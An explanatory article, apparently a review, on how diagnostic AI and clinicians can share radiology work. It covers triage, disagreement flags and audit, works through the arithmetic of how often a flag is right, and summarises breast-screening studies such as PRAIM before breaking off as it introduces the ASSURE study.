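# Diagnostic AI with a clinician in the loop: disagreement flags, triage, audit and oversight

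## How can diagnostic work be shared between an AI system and a clinician?

Diagnostic AI is software that takes a patient's medical data and returns a result to help with diagnosis, such as a score, a mark on an image or, sometimes, a draft report. The data are usually an image, such as a chest X-ray, a mammogram (an X-ray of the breast) or a photograph of the retina, but newer systems also use written notes and conversations. Most diagnostic AI is for radiology, the specialty that reads medical images. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, has cleared over 700 radiology models, roughly three-quarters of all medical AI devices, according to Works in Progress' *AI isn't replacing radiologists*. Most of these models look for a single finding in one type of image.

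Clinicians were sharing diagnostic work with software before modern AI. The FDA approved computer-aided diagnosis for mammograms in 1998, and by 2010 US clinicians used it to read about 74% of mammograms. Clinics that adopted it did more biopsies but did not find more cancer, according to Works in Progress. Both the software and the way clinicians used it contributed to this, so the division of labour deserves separate attention. A hospital can use the same model to shorten a queue, catch missed tumours or replace a reader, and the model's mistakes do different harm in each role.

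### The route of one scan

When a patient with a cough has a chest X-ray, a radiographer takes the image and it joins a worklist, the queue of scans waiting for a radiologist. A radiologist then opens it and writes down the findings. Two people often share the reporting. At the hospital in *A DeepSeek-powered AI system for automated chest radiograph interpretation in clinical practice*, a junior physician drafts the report, and a senior physician checks it, signs it and releases it to the hospital's records. An AI can enter this process at five points.

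| Point of entry | What the clinician sees | Who decides | Error it should catch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the clinician (triage) | The same scans in a different order, sometimes with an alert | The clinician, on every scan | An urgent case that waits too long |
| Alongside the clinician | AI marks or scores during the reading | The clinician | A finding that the eye passes over |
| After a first opinion, before signing (disagreement flag) | Nothing, unless the AI's result differs from the clinician's | The same clinician on a second look, or a colleague | A miss or a false alarm, while the report can still change |
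| After signing (audit) | Signed reports that the AI's results contradict | A reviewer, who may correct the report and contact the patient | A miss that has already left the department |
| In place of the clinician | Only the cases that the AI hands over | The AI, on the cases it settles | None directly: the aim is to save clinicians' time |

Triage changes the order of the work or who does it. *Artificial Intelligence Across the Radiology Workflow*, a 2026 review, contrasts a worklist in order of arrival with one in order of AI-predicted urgency. Moving one scan up the list moves others down, so a patient whose collapsed lung the software misses may wait longer than before. Triage can also match cases to readers. *Human–AI interaction and collaboration in radiology* (2026) summarises a field study in which radiologists in Denmark and Kenya said they could imagine software sending scans with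 findings to senior colleagues and apparently normal ones to juniors for checking.

*Implementation of artificial intelligence in thoracic imaging*, a European guide from 2023, distinguishes two ways AI can work alongside a radiologist. A concurrent reader shows its results while the radiologist interprets the scan, whereas the radiologist switches on a second reader only after reading the scan unaided. AI can also do more of the work by drafting the report. At the hospital with the DeepSeek-powered system, the radiologist pastes in the software's draft, which takes about three seconds, and then edits it. In all three arrangements the radiologist makes the decision, but may still accept bad advice (automation bias) or give good advice too little weight (automation neglect).

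A disagreement flag keeps the radiologist's first opinion free of the AI's influence. The radiologist and the software read the scan separately, and a notice appears only if their results conflict, so routine cases go through without interruption. *Human–AI interaction and collaboration in radiology* describes one version in which language-processing software compares the radiologist's transcribed report with the findings of a separate image model and raises an alert if they differ. However, no alert appears when the radiologist and the software make the same mistake.

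Audit uses the same comparison later, when the patient may already have gone home reassured. Its second purpose is teaching, and hospitals used audit this way long before AI. In the English breast screening programme, readers review the earlier mammograms of women later found to have cancer. According to the programme's guidance on such cancers, *Breast screening*, these reviews have made readers better at spotting small tumours.

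Replacement is the rarest arrangement and has the tightest limits. IDx-DR, a system that screens for eye damage from diabetes, can issue a result in the United States without any physician looking at the image. According to Works in Progress, the patient must be an adult with no earlier diagnosis of the disease, and the software needs two photographs of at least 1,000 by 1,000 pixels. If glare, a small pupil or poor focus spoils the picture, the software must stop and refer the patient to an eye specialist. Handing a case to a clinician under a rule like this, instead of having the AI decide it, is called deferral.

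### How to measure accuracy

All five arrangements depend on a few measures, and one invented example illustrates most of them. Suppose 1,000 people have a scan and 10 of them have the disease, so the prevalence (the share of people who have the disease) is 1%. The software scores each scan from 0 to 100, and the hospital sets a threshold of 50 and counts scans that score above it as positive.

Say that 8 of the 10 diseased people score above 50. Sensitivity, the share of diseased cases that the software calls positive, is then 80%. Of the 990 healthy people, 891 score below 50, so specificity, the share of healthy cases that it calls negative, is 90%. That sounds respectable. But the other 99 healthy people also count as positive, which makes 107 positives, of which 8 are right. The positive predictive value (PPV), the share of positive calls that turn out to be correct, is 8 in 107, or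 7.5%. In general:

PPV = (sensitivity × prevalence) ÷ (sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence))

Moving the threshold reduces one type of error but increases the other. At a threshold of 80, the software might catch only 6 of the 10 but raise 20 false alarms instead of 99, for a PPV of 23%.

Prevalence matters just as much. In an emergency department where 200 of 1,000 patients have the disease, the same software, at its original threshold, produces 160 correct positives and 80 false ones, so its PPV rises to 67%. Its negative results become less reliable, with 40 of 760 wrong, compared with 2 of 893 before. Nina Kottler, a radiologist who oversees clinical AI at the company Radiology Partners, says in *Getting Along With AI* (Orenstein, 2025) that where disease is rare, software is better at ruling it out than at finding it.

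The PPV of a disagreement flag can be lower than the software's overall PPV, because the radiologist may already have found most of the true cases. In the earlier example of 1,000 people with 10 cases, if the radiologist finds 7, only 3 remain among the scans called normal. If the software flags 2 of those 3, along with 95 healthy people whose scans the radiologist also called normal, 2 of the 97 flags are correct.

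Screening tests people who have no symptoms. Recall means calling a screened person back for further tests. An interval cancer is one diagnosed between screening rounds, after a screen that readers judged normal. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (Kelly, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) covered 115,973 women at five UK services. For every 1,000 women screened, the services recalled about 40 and found cancer in about 8. About 3 more had an interval cancer in the three years before their next screen.

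Measured sensitivity depends on whether a study counts those later cancers. When Kelly and colleagues counted only the cancers that screening had found, their AI's sensitivity was 91.3%. When they also counted interval cancers and those found at the next round, it was 54.1%, and the first human reader's was 43.7%. Anyone comparing two systems needs to know which cancers each study counted and how long it followed the patients.

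### One reader or two

Breast screening has the most developed rules for handling disagreement, because many countries already have two people read every mammogram. *Service and clinical impacts of reader bias in breast cancer screening* notes that double reading, with a third person to settle differences, is the standard in Europe, while one radiologist reading alone is the norm in the United States. Double reading is mandatory in England. The English programme's guidance for image readers, *Breast screening*, lets each service choose how to settle differences, which it calls arbitration. The service may use a third reader or a small panel. It may also arbitrate cases where both readers want a recall, to lower a high recall rate.

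A second reader finds more cancers but also raises more false alarms. *Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading* analysed 99,013 screens. The first radiologist recalled 2,928 women, of whom 616 had cancer. A second radiologist, who did not know the first one's decision, added 612 recalls and 82 cancers. About 13% of those extra recalls found cancer, compared with 21% of the first radiologist's.

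An arbitrator can cancel an unnecessary recall but cannot find a cancer that both readers missed, because arbitrators look only at cases that someone has already marked. Diagnostic Imaging's *Double Reading with Arbitration Improves Cancer Detection from Mammograms* reported that UK researchers examined the records of 805,206 women and found that double reading with arbitration recalled fewer women and detected more cancers than single reading.

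An AI's role therefore depends on whether one radiologist or two read each mammogram. Under single reading, the AI can supply the missing second opinion, as marks on the screen or as a flag. There is no arbitrator, so the same radiologist settles any disagreement. Single reading may also produce more false alarms for the AI to remove. *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening* (Sossavi, Roy and Molière, 2026) reviewed two US programmes, where radiologists without AI recalled 11.8% and about 7% of women. Seven of the double-reading programmes in the same review recalled between 2% and 4%, though one German centre recalled over 13%.

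Under double reading the second opinion exists and costs a specialist's time. The AI can take over that seat, and the machinery for settling disputes is already there. Much then depends on what the AI's vote counts for:

- In the commonest design in the review by Sossavi and colleagues, the AI replaces one reader, and a human settles any difference between the AI and the remaining one. A leaner variant drops the arbitrator and recalls every woman whom either of them marks.
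- The AI's vote can count only when it matches the first reader's. In any other case a second human reads the scan as before. *Assessing artificial intelligence in breast screening with stratified results* tests this design and a stricter one, in which the AI can stand in for the second reader only when both results are "do not recall".
- Two humans read as usual, and the AI checks the women they agreed to send home. If its score is high, an arbitrator looks again. This is a disagreement flag in its purest form, and it saves no reading time.
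- The AI's score sets the number of readers. In the Swedish MASAI trial, scans with the top score of 10 went to two radiologists and the rest to one. Other designs let the AI clear the lowest scores with no reader at all, and some also recall the highest automatically.

Official advice has not settled on one of these. The European Commission's *European guidelines on breast cancer screening and diagnosis*, as of July 2026, suggest AI support for double reading but advise against replacing double reading with a single reader plus AI. Both recommendations are conditional and rest on very low-certainty evidence. England is testing the approach the guidelines advise against. NHS England's *First women join world-leading AI-assisted NHS breast screening trial* announced a study of nearly 700,000 women that will examine whether most mammograms need only one specialist when AI assists.

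### Separate roles or shared reading

Most radiologists who write about AI want it as an assistant. They argue that a radiologist with AI should do better than either alone because human and software errors only partly overlap. People overlook things when they are tired or distracted, while software fails on unfamiliar images and lacks the patient's history. The European Society of Breast Imaging holds a cautious form of this view. Its recommendations, by Schiaffino, Bernardi and colleagues (2025) in *ESR Essentials*, treat AI as an optional aid whose findings the radiologist may overrule without explaining why in the report.

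In a July 2025 editorial in *Radiology*, Pranav Rajpurkar, who researches medical AI at Harvard, and Eric Topol, a cardiologist at Scripps Research, argued against the assistive view. They wrote that AI assistance has often failed to improve radiologists' results, because people who see an AI's answer while forming their own tend to rely on it too much or too little. "Radiologists don't know when to trust AI and when to trust themselves," Rajpurkar said in RSNA's *Researchers Advocate for Separate Roles Between AI and Humans* (2025), a press release from the radiological society that owns the journal. They propose giving the AI and the radiologist separate parts of the work, in one of three forms.

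In the AI-first model, software starts the work, for example by gathering the relevant history from the patient's records, and the radiologist then interprets the scan. Rajpurkar and Topol concede that systems must get much better at handling such context before hospitals can use them widely. In the doctor-first model, the radiologist reads the scan and the AI turns the findings into a concise conclusion with recommendations for follow-up. Carey reports in *Informatics leaders propose AI model integration framework* that Rajpurkar and Topol favour case allocation, which divides patients instead of tasks. Some cases go to the AI alone, some to a radiologist alone and the rest to both. The allocation may depend on whether the AI can rule out a scan as normal, on a risk score or on the complexity of the case.

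Under these definitions, only case allocation takes any diagnosis away from the radiologist, but the line is not firm. In one example from the RSNA release, a trauma centre uses the AI-first model to review chest X-rays overnight, which goes well beyond fetching records. The two authors expect the boundaries between their models to blur, according to Radiology Business' *Noted scientists urge imaging groups to consider ‘division of labor’*.

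Curtis Langlotz, a Stanford radiologist who has worked with AI since the 1980s, thinks the disappointing studies show that clinicians need training in how to use AI, and that the combination is still better than either alone. But he and Rajpurkar disagree less than this suggests. In the same article by Orenstein, Langlotz accepts that it might be best for AI to work without oversight on screening scans that are almost certainly normal. Rajpurkar, who co-founded a company that sells radiology AI, acknowledges there that the evidence of bias comes from narrow tools and that broader systems might produce different results. In *Third annual transplant AI symposium*, Rajpurkar later proposes bringing back some assistance. The AI would read the cases on which it is confident, and clinicians would read the others, seeing the AI's advice only when they are unsure.

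If only the AI or only the clinician reads a scan, there is no second result to compare, so a mistake goes through unless a later audit finds it. Advocates of separation give this problem little attention. The disagreement flag is a compromise between the two positions. Both the AI and the clinician read every case, but the clinician commits to an opinion before seeing the AI's result. This doubles the reading, so it is worth doing only if the AI is right often enough when the two disagree.

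## When the AI and the clinician disagree, how often is the AI right?

How often the AI is right depends mainly on which of the two called the scan positive. Suppose 100 of 10,000 scans show a disease. The clinician and the AI both have a sensitivity of 90%, but the clinician's specificity is 97% and the AI's is 95%. Assume for now that their errors are independent, so the AI is no more likely to miss a diseased case when the clinician misses it, and no more likely to raise a false alarm when the clinician does.

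The clinician then misses 10 of the 100 diseased cases, and the AI catches 9 of those 10. Of the 9,900 healthy people, the clinician rightly passes 9,603, and the AI wrongly marks 5% of them, or 480. Filling in the other cells in the same way gives a two-by-two table:

| | Clinician positive | Clinician negative |
|---|---|---|
| AI positive | 96 scans, 81 diseased | 489 scans, 9 diseased |
| AI negative | 291 scans, 9 diseased | 9,124 scans, 1 diseased |

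A disagreement flag appears on the 489 scans that only the AI called positive. Nine of them are cases the clinician missed, so the flag's PPV is 1.8%, compared with 15% for the same software over all the scans. On the 291 scans that only the clinician called positive, the AI is right 282 times, or 97%. When a disease is this rare and the two disagree, the one that calls the scan negative is nearly always right.

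### Why so few flags are right

Ling, Pai and colleagues (2014), in *A Bayesian framework for estimating the incremental value of a diagnostic test*, give the probability of each cell for any two imperfect tests. Dividing the real misses by all the flags gives:

PPV of a flag = p × Sa × (1 − Sc) ÷ [p × Sa × (1 − Sc) + (1 − p) × (1 − Ca) × Cc]

Here p is the prevalence, Sa and Sc are the sensitivities of the AI and the clinician, and Ca and Cc are their specificities.

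The formula is easier to read in odds. Among patients whose scans the clinician called negative, about one has the disease for every 960 who don't. A positive result from the AI multiplies those odds by its sensitivity divided by its false-alarm rate, which is 0.90 ÷ 0.05, or 18. The AI therefore flags one real miss for about every 53 false alarms.

A better clinician therefore makes the flags less reliable. If the clinician's sensitivity were 95%, only 5 misses would remain, and the PPV would fall to 0.9% with no change in the software. The AI's specificity also matters far more than its sensitivity. Raising the threshold to give a sensitivity of 70% and a specificity of 99.5% increases the multiplier from 18 to 140. With the original clinician, the AI would then raise about 55 flags, 7 of them real misses, for a PPV of 13%.

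The stricter setting avoids 432 false flags but fails to flag two real misses. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how long it takes to dismiss a flag. In the GEMINI breast screening study, *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*, readers handled about 90% of the AI's extra cases at least as fast as a routine mammogram, which takes 59 seconds on average. At that speed, dismissing 432 false flags would take about seven hours. Many departments would spend that time to catch two cancers, though perhaps not to catch two minor fractures.

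GEMINI also compared two thresholds. The AI flagged 1,345 women's scans for an additional look, and the readers recalled 55 of the women and found 11 cancers. In a simulation, a stricter threshold would have flagged 896 women's scans, including those of 10 of the 11 women with cancer. The study reports a positive predictive value of 20%, which is the share of recalled women who had cancer. A reader reviewing all the flagged scans would find cancer in 0.8% of them.

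### When both miss the same cases

It is optimistic to assume that the AI and the clinician err independently, because a faint or tiny abnormality is hard for anyone to see, and often for software too. *Two-test algorithms for infectious disease diagnosis* states the general rule that if two tests tend to err together, the second one's sensitivity falls among the cases that the first one called negative. A flag depends entirely on those cases, so the AI's sensitivity on the clinician's misses is the number that matters. Manufacturers' overall sensitivity figures can be a poor guide to it.

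Suppose the AI still finds 90 of the 100 diseased cases, but the clinician also found 87 of those 90. The AI then catches only 3 of the clinician's 10 misses.

| AI setting | Misses caught if errors are independent | PPV of a flag | Misses caught if errors overlap | PPV of a flag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% sensitivity, 95% specificity | 9 of 10 | 1.8% | 3 of 10 | 0.6% |
| 70% sensitivity, 99.5% specificity | 7 of 10 | 13% | 2 of 10 | 4% |

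Ling and colleagues handle this with a covariance, which measures how far two results move together. It is subtracted from the term Sa × (1 − Sc) in both places where that term appears in the formula. The covariance is zero if the two results are independent, and its maximum is the smaller sensitivity minus the product of the two. With two sensitivities of 90%, the maximum is 0.90 − 0.81, or 0.09, and at that value the AI catches none of the clinician's misses. If the AI catches 3 of every 10 misses, the covariance is 0.06.

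In *A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests*, Fanshawe, Nicholson and colleagues (2024) calculated how many cases two tests find together when each has a sensitivity of 90%. They find 99% if their errors are independent, but 94.5% if their results have a correlation of 0.5, and 92.2% if it is 0.75. The paper also includes data from patients who took the same stool test for bowel cancer twice. The first test missed one of ten cancers, and the repeat missed it too, so repeating the test found no additional cancers. Ten cancers is a small sample, and an AI differs more from a radiologist than a test does from its own repeat.

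In a larger sample, the software missed many of the same cancers as radiologists. *Enhancing Early Detection of Contralateral Breast Cancer in Breast Cancer Survivors* covered 454 cancers in the opposite breast of women who had already had breast cancer. The software found 60% of them on mammograms. Of the 211 that radiologists had missed on the mammogram, it found 66, or 31%, about half as many as expected if its misses were unrelated to theirs. The gap was wider for the AI that Kelly and colleagues tested, which caught 91% of the cancers found at screening but only 25% of the interval cancers. Some interval cancers were probably not yet visible, so that comparison overstates how much the AI's misses overlap with radiologists'.

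The AI and the clinician can also raise false alarms on the same scans, which slightly reduces the number of false flags, because a scan that the clinician has already called positive produces no flag. HealthDay's *AI correctly localized almost one third of interval cancers* describes software that marked 27% of the scans that radiologists had wrongly called positive and 14% of those they had correctly called negative. In the worked example, doubling the AI's false-alarm rate on the clinician's false positives would remove only about 15 of the 480 false flags. Diagnostic Imaging (2025) reports that Shahrvini and colleagues at UCLA found even less overlap, with 13% of false positives shared. In 25 of those 71 shared false positives, the radiologist and the software had no finding in common.

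### The arithmetic against real scans

*Retrospective comparison of three commercial artificial intelligence algorithms* (Järlevi, Lindbom and colleagues, 2026) tested three products that look for bleeding inside the skull on 3,902 head scans from an emergency hospital in Stockholm. An on-call radiologist, usually a trainee, had read each scan first, and a specialist had read it again within a few days. Experts then reviewed the 385 scans on which any reader or algorithm had reported a possible bleed. They confirmed bleeding in 176 and ruled it out in 209. The 385 scans include some on which everybody agreed, so the number of disagreements is smaller.

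The on-call radiologists missed 24 bleeds. The best algorithm, made by Aidoc, caught 17 of them and raised at most 39 false flags, for a PPV of at least 30%, close to the 36% that the independence formula predicts. For one of the two anonymous products, the formula's prediction is far too high, at 14% compared with an actual PPV of about 3%. That product's overall sensitivity was 64%, so it should have caught about 15 of the 24 missed bleeds, but it caught 3 and raised up to 94 false flags. Most of the bleeds that the radiologists missed were thin collections of blood near the top of the brain.

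The specialists missed only 8 bleeds, and Aidoc's software caught 6 of them. With the same maximum of 39 false flags, the PPV could be as low as 13%. As in the worked example, a better clinician lowers the PPV because the same software has fewer missed bleeds to find.

Järlevi and colleagues estimate that the on-call radiologist and Aidoc's software together would find 96% of bleeds, up from 86% for the radiologist alone. They call this an upper bound, and it assumes the radiologist accepts every correct flag and dismisses every false one. False flags may often be easy to dismiss. For example, one product's most common mistake was to mark the falx, a normal fold of membrane between the two halves of the brain, as a bleed.

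Flags were right much more often on heart scans at an Israeli hospital. In *Evaluation of AI-based detection of incidental pulmonary emboli in cardiac CT angiography*, Brin, Gilat and colleagues (2025) used software to look for pulmonary emboli (clots in the arteries of the lungs) on 1,534 scans that radiologists had read without AI. A second program checked whether the radiologists' reports mentioned a clot. On 17 scans, the first program detected a clot and the second found no mention of one. Reviewers who knew neither result confirmed clots in 12 of the 17.

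In two of those 12 cases, the radiologist had reported the clot, but the program that processed the reports failed to detect the finding. That leaves 15 true disagreements, and the AI was right in 10 of them (67%). About 1.4% of these patients had a clot, which is nearly as rare as the disease in the worked example. The flags were more reliable than in that example because radiologists who were examining the heart missed 10 of the 22 clots, and the software raised only 5 false alarms in about 1,500 scans without a clot.

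A correct flag was not always useful. Seven of the ten missed clots were in the smallest branches of the arteries, and doctors disagree about whether treating clots there helps. Brin and colleagues cite one study in which finding more of these clots with AI did not significantly change short-term survival, and another in which untreated patients had more new clots than expected.

The lung-nodule results look far worse for the AI. Sodhi-Kalra, Jha and Digumarthy (2026), in *AI in Lung Nodules on Chest CT*, compared the output of an FDA-cleared tool with radiologists' reports on 650 chest CTs and found at least one discrepancy in 546 (84%). A senior chest radiologist reviewed these and agreed with the original report in all but two.

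But the radiologists could see the AI's output while they wrote their reports. If it marked a nodule they had overlooked, they could add it to the report, leaving no discrepancy to count. The study therefore mostly counts disagreements that remained after the radiologist had a chance to consider the AI's answer and reject it, so 2 in 546 does not estimate how often a disagreement flag would be right.

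The 84% also reflects a very broad definition of disagreement, which includes differences in the number of nodules and in their size, type and location. Of the 546 discrepancies, 340 concerned nodules that could affect the patient's care, and 180 of these were about whether the nodule was there. Even the group of 340 may be too broad, because the paper gives 6 mm as a typical minimum size for such nodules but its examples include missed nodules of 4 mm and 2 mm. A flag based on this definition would interrupt five reports out of six, so a usable flag has to ignore differences that would not change the patient's care.

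### Clinician positive, AI negative

In the worked example, the AI would be right in nearly all the disagreements over scans that only the clinician called positive. Real screening data show a similar pattern. AuntMinnie's *Do radiologists trust mammography AI software?* gives figures from ScreenTrustCAD, a Swedish study in which two radiologists and an AI read each mammogram. Among recalled women, 2.5% had cancer when both radiologists marked the scan and the AI did not, compared with 34.2% when all three marked it.

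Departments still seldom review these cases as disagreements. One reason is that a positive call already leads to a further scan, a biopsy or a discussion with colleagues, any of which can correct a false alarm, whereas a miss prompts no such check. The other reason is that acting on a wrong negative from the AI would leave disease undiagnosed. In the worked example, cancelling all 291 of the clinician's unsupported positives would spare 282 healthy people more tests but send home 9 of the 90 diseased people whom the clinician had found, or about one lost diagnosis for every 31 people spared.

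*Using deep learning to assist readers during the arbitration process* estimated this trade-off on 2,257 screening examinations that had led to a recall. Letting the AI dismiss the findings it scored lowest would have prevented 30% of the false-positive recalls but lowered sensitivity from 96.7% to 91.1%. The cancers lost can also be aggressive. In *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, Lehnen, Polenske and colleagues (2026) describe a German screening unit that sent scans to a consensus meeting if either of two radiologists or the AI marked them. Subtracting the paper's totals leaves 1,041 scans that only radiologists had marked. These included 13 cancers, four of which were triple-negative, an aggressive type.

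All of this assumes that the disease is rare. *External validation of an artificial intelligence tool for fracture detection in children* tested software on children with brittle bones, in whom fractures are common. The AI was right in only 7 of the 59 instances where most of the seven radiologists saw a fracture and it did not, and in 3 of the 27 where it saw a fracture and most of them did not. A majority of seven radiologists is also much harder to outperform than the single clinician whose reading would normally be flagged.

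### Who decides which of them was right

Every figure so far depends on a reference standard, the method a study uses to settle who truly had the disease. The simplest choice is the radiologist's own report, but then a study can't show how often the AI is right when the two disagree, because every disagreement counts as an AI error. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Prospective Diagnostic Accuracy and Technical Feasibility of Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Rib Fracture Detection*, ran an AI silently on 23,251 X-ray examinations and used the reports as the truth. They counted 1,357 false positives, where the AI marked a fracture that the report did not mention. They then looked at 11 of these in patients who had also had a CT scan, and 7 had real fractures. They picked the 11 as illustrations, so 7 in 11 can't be used to estimate how often the AI was right, but it shows that some of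 the errors counted against the AI were the radiologists'.

Sending only the disputed scans to an expert is better, but a case that everyone missed still counts as healthy. Järlevi and colleagues did not re-examine the 3,517 scans that both radiologists and all three algorithms had called negative, and Brin and colleagues did not re-examine the scans that all their readers had called negative. In the worked example with overlapping errors, the clinician and the AI both miss 7 diseased people. A study that checked only the scans that at least one of them had marked would find 93 cases instead of 100, and would overestimate the sensitivity of each as 97% instead of 90%. The AI would also appear to have caught all 3 of the clinician's misses, when it had actually caught 3 of 10.

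This is why the review *Diagnostic test evaluation methodology* says that researchers typically advise against retesting only the discordant cases. This bias doesn't affect the flag's PPV, because the expert reviews every flag. It does affect estimates of sensitivity and overlap, which depend on the cases that both the clinician and the AI missed. The 454 breast cancers are more informative for these estimates because they include cancers that neither the radiologist nor the software detected on the mammogram but that ultrasound and other methods found.

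The expert can also be wrong, and with so many false flags, even a low error rate can inflate the measured PPV. If an expert reviews the 489 flags, recognises all 9 real misses and wrongly confirms 2% of the 480 false ones, that adds about 10 apparent misses and raises the measured PPV from 1.8% to 3.8%. An expert who knows what the original report said may err in the other direction by defending it.

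How often the AI appears to be right also depends on how long a study follows the patients. In *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* (Warren, Venton and colleagues, 2026), 22 readers arbitrated old British mammograms, with an AI in place of the second reader. They overruled the AI on 93 women who did have cancer. Screening had found only 13 of those cancers at the time. The other 80 were found between screens or at the next round three years later, so a study with short follow-up would have counted the AI's calls on those women as false alarms. But in 36 of the 84 women whose cancer location was known, the AI had marked the wrong place, so counting all 93 calls as correct would overstate how often it was right.

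A hospital cannot solve these problems by counting how often its AI and its clinicians agree. Ling and colleagues point out that the two-by-two table has five unknowns (the prevalence, two sensitivities and two specificities) but provides only three independent numbers. Allowing for overlap in misses and in false alarms adds two more unknowns. Their method takes some of these values from outside estimates, so its results are only as good as those estimates. Re-reading a random sample of the scans that both called negative would provide direct evidence, but many scans would need re-reading, because even with heavily overlapping errors, the worked example has only one missed case in about 1,300 such scans.

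## Do alerts on disagreement find missed cancers in breast screening?

Disagreement alerts do find missed cancers, roughly one extra for every 1,000 women screened. In Germany, Hungary and Scotland, alerts led radiologists to cancers on mammograms that at least one of them had called normal. A US study reports a similar gain, but it introduced two AI functions together, so it is unclear how much the alerts contributed. The review workload per extra cancer varies far more than the number of extra cancers found per 1,000 women. Radiologists reviewed about 11 flagged scans for each extra cancer in Germany and about 120 in Scotland, mainly because the AI's threshold differed and more people had already read the Scottish scans.

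### PRAIM: the alert goes back to the same radiologist

The PRAIM study ran inside Germany's national screening programme from July 2021 to February 2023. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) reports its results for 461,818 women aged 50 to 69. At 12 sites, 119 radiologists read the women's mammograms, with two reading each one independently. If either finds it suspicious, both discuss it with a head radiologist at a consensus conference, which decides whether to recall the woman.

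The software, from the German company Vara, scored each mammogram before a radiologist opened it. It tagged 57% of scans as normal, and radiologists could see this tag in their worklist. It also selected the most suspicious 1.5% for what Vara calls a safety net. The radiologist saw no sign of this while reading the scan, and an alert appeared only if they called it normal. The alert marked the suspicious region, and the radiologist had to accept or reject the suggestion. The remaining scans, about 40%, had neither a tag nor an alert.

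Vara used a different model for each function. It tuned the tagging model for high sensitivity, so that few cancers would be tagged normal, and the safety-net model for high specificity, so that few healthy women's scans would trigger an alert.

Among the 260,739 women in the AI group, the safety net selected 3,959 scans. Radiologists using the software had already marked 1,726 of these as suspicious, which left 2,233 alerts. They accepted 1,077 (48%) of the alerts, which sent those scans to the consensus conference. The conferences recalled 541 of these women and cleared the rest. Further tests found cancer in 204 of those recalled.

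About 9% of the alerts therefore led to a cancer diagnosis, five times the share in the worked example of the previous section. Recalls that followed an alert led to a cancer diagnosis 38% of the time, compared with 14.5% for all recalls in the AI group.

These 204 cancers, or 0.8 per 1,000 women, are better treated as an upper limit on how many extra cancers were found directly because of the alerts. Eisemann and colleagues write that they would otherwise have been missed, which probably overstates the AI's contribution. The paper counts an alert as accepted when the radiologist who saw it changes the assessment, but each scan had two readers. If the other reader had already marked the scan, the woman would have gone to a consensus conference without the alert.

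Nobody yet knows how many of the 1,156 rejected alerts were right. The study followed women for at least 200 days, which is too short to find most interval cancers.

### Radiologists chose when to use the AI

Radiologists in PRAIM decided for each scan whether to open it in Vara's viewer or in their usual software, so assignment to the AI group was not random. A scan entered that group if at least one of its two readers used Vara's viewer. For 152,970 of the 260,739 women in the group, only one reader did.

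Because the normal tags were visible in the worklist, some radiologists read all the tagged scans in Vara's viewer and then switched to their usual software for the rest. They switched because a consensus conference is easier to run when everyone has marked the scan in the same software, and because Vara's viewer lacked a zoom function that helps with suspicious scans for part of the study. This put more of the scans likely to contain cancer in the comparison group, which made the AI look less useful than it was.

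Even a slight preference of this kind can distort measured cancer detection. In an illustration by Eisemann and colleagues, viewer use of 61.7% versus 66.8% creates a 13.6% difference in measured detection when the true rates are identical.

The researchers learned about the problem while they were still collecting data and replaced their original analysis. For each scan, they estimated a propensity score, the probability that at least one reader would use the AI, given which radiologists read the scan and whether it had a normal tag. They then used overlap weighting, which weights each scan read with AI by its probability of being read without AI, and each scan read without AI by its probability of being read with it. Suppose a pair of radiologists reads 100 untagged scans, 90 with AI and 10 without. The 90 scans get a weight of 0.1 each and the 10 get a weight of 0.9 each, so each group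 has a total weight of 9. After weighting, the two groups have the same mix of readers and tags. Scans from pairs who almost always or almost never used the AI contribute little to the comparison.

The table shows how much this changes the results. The middle row uses a simpler correction, calculated from the paper's counts. It gives both groups the same share of scans with normal tags but does not adjust for who read them.

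| Per 1,000 women | Cancers found, AI group | Cancers found, comparison group | Recalls, AI group | Recalls, comparison group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw figures | 6.4 | 6.0 | 44.5 | 38.4 |
| Same share of normal tags | 6.9 | 5.6 | 46.6 | 36.4 |
| Overlap weighting (published result) | 6.7 | 5.7 | 37.4 | 38.3 |

The gain in detection looks fairly solid. It appears in all three rows, and the published estimate is a 17.6% increase (95% confidence interval 5.7% to 30.8%). The finding of an unchanged recall rate is more fragile because it depends on the statistical model and doesn't appear in the raw counts. In those counts, the AI group clearly had more recalls, and correcting for the tags widens the gap. The gap disappears only when the analysis also accounts for who read the scans, which suggests that the radiologists who used the AI most already tended to recall more women. That is plausible,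 since recall habits differ between radiologists.

In one of several tests of the model, Eisemann and colleagues replaced the AI with a placebo that could have no effect. The estimated difference in detection was close to zero (0.8%), as it should have been. But the confidence interval ran from −9.9% to 11.6%, so the result doesn't rule out a moderate bias.

### What else changed in PRAIM

An alert that appears only after a normal reading can add recalls but can't remove any. The 541 recalls after accepted alerts amount to about 2 per 1,000 women. If the overall recall rate really stayed level, something else must have offset these, most likely the normal tag. Eisemann and colleagues suggest that radiologists may be less inclined to recall a woman whose scan has this tag, and that automation bias may therefore be beneficial here.

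Radiologists still recalled 1,905 women in the AI group whose scans the software had tagged as normal, and 20 of them, or about 1 in 95, had cancer. Eisemann and colleagues later calculated that if nobody had read the scans tagged as normal, detection would still have been 16.7% higher than in the comparison group and recalls 15% lower. PRAIM's headline results therefore reflect both the tags and the alerts.

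Of the additional 1.0 cancers per 1,000 women, 0.6 were ductal carcinoma in situ (DCIS), abnormal cells that have not spread beyond the milk ducts and may never do so. Invasive cancers, which are more important to find, rose from 4.8 to 5.2 per 1,000, but this difference could be due to chance. Of the 204 cancers found after alerts, 142 were invasive, a higher proportion than among the additional cancers.

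Eisemann and colleagues disclose that Vara paid for the study and helped to design it, collect and interpret the data, and write the paper. Three authors are Vara employees with stock options, and five are radiologists who took part as Vara's customers. Two researchers at the University of Lübeck did the statistical analysis. The anonymised data and the code are public, so outsiders can check the weighting.

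### ASSURE: a second specialist reviews the scan

In the United States, one radiologist usually reads each mammogram, so a second opinion on a flagged scan requires another reader. The ASSURE study (AI-Supported Safeguard Review Evaluation) tested a system that adds one at 109 imaging sites in four states. *Increasing cancer detection in dense breasts* (Ng, Louis and colleagues, 2025) describes the system's two stages. The radiologist first reads the scan with the AI's marks on the screen. The software then checks for findings the radiologist may have missed and sends any scan with a possible miss to a breast imaging specialist for what the company calls a safeguard review.

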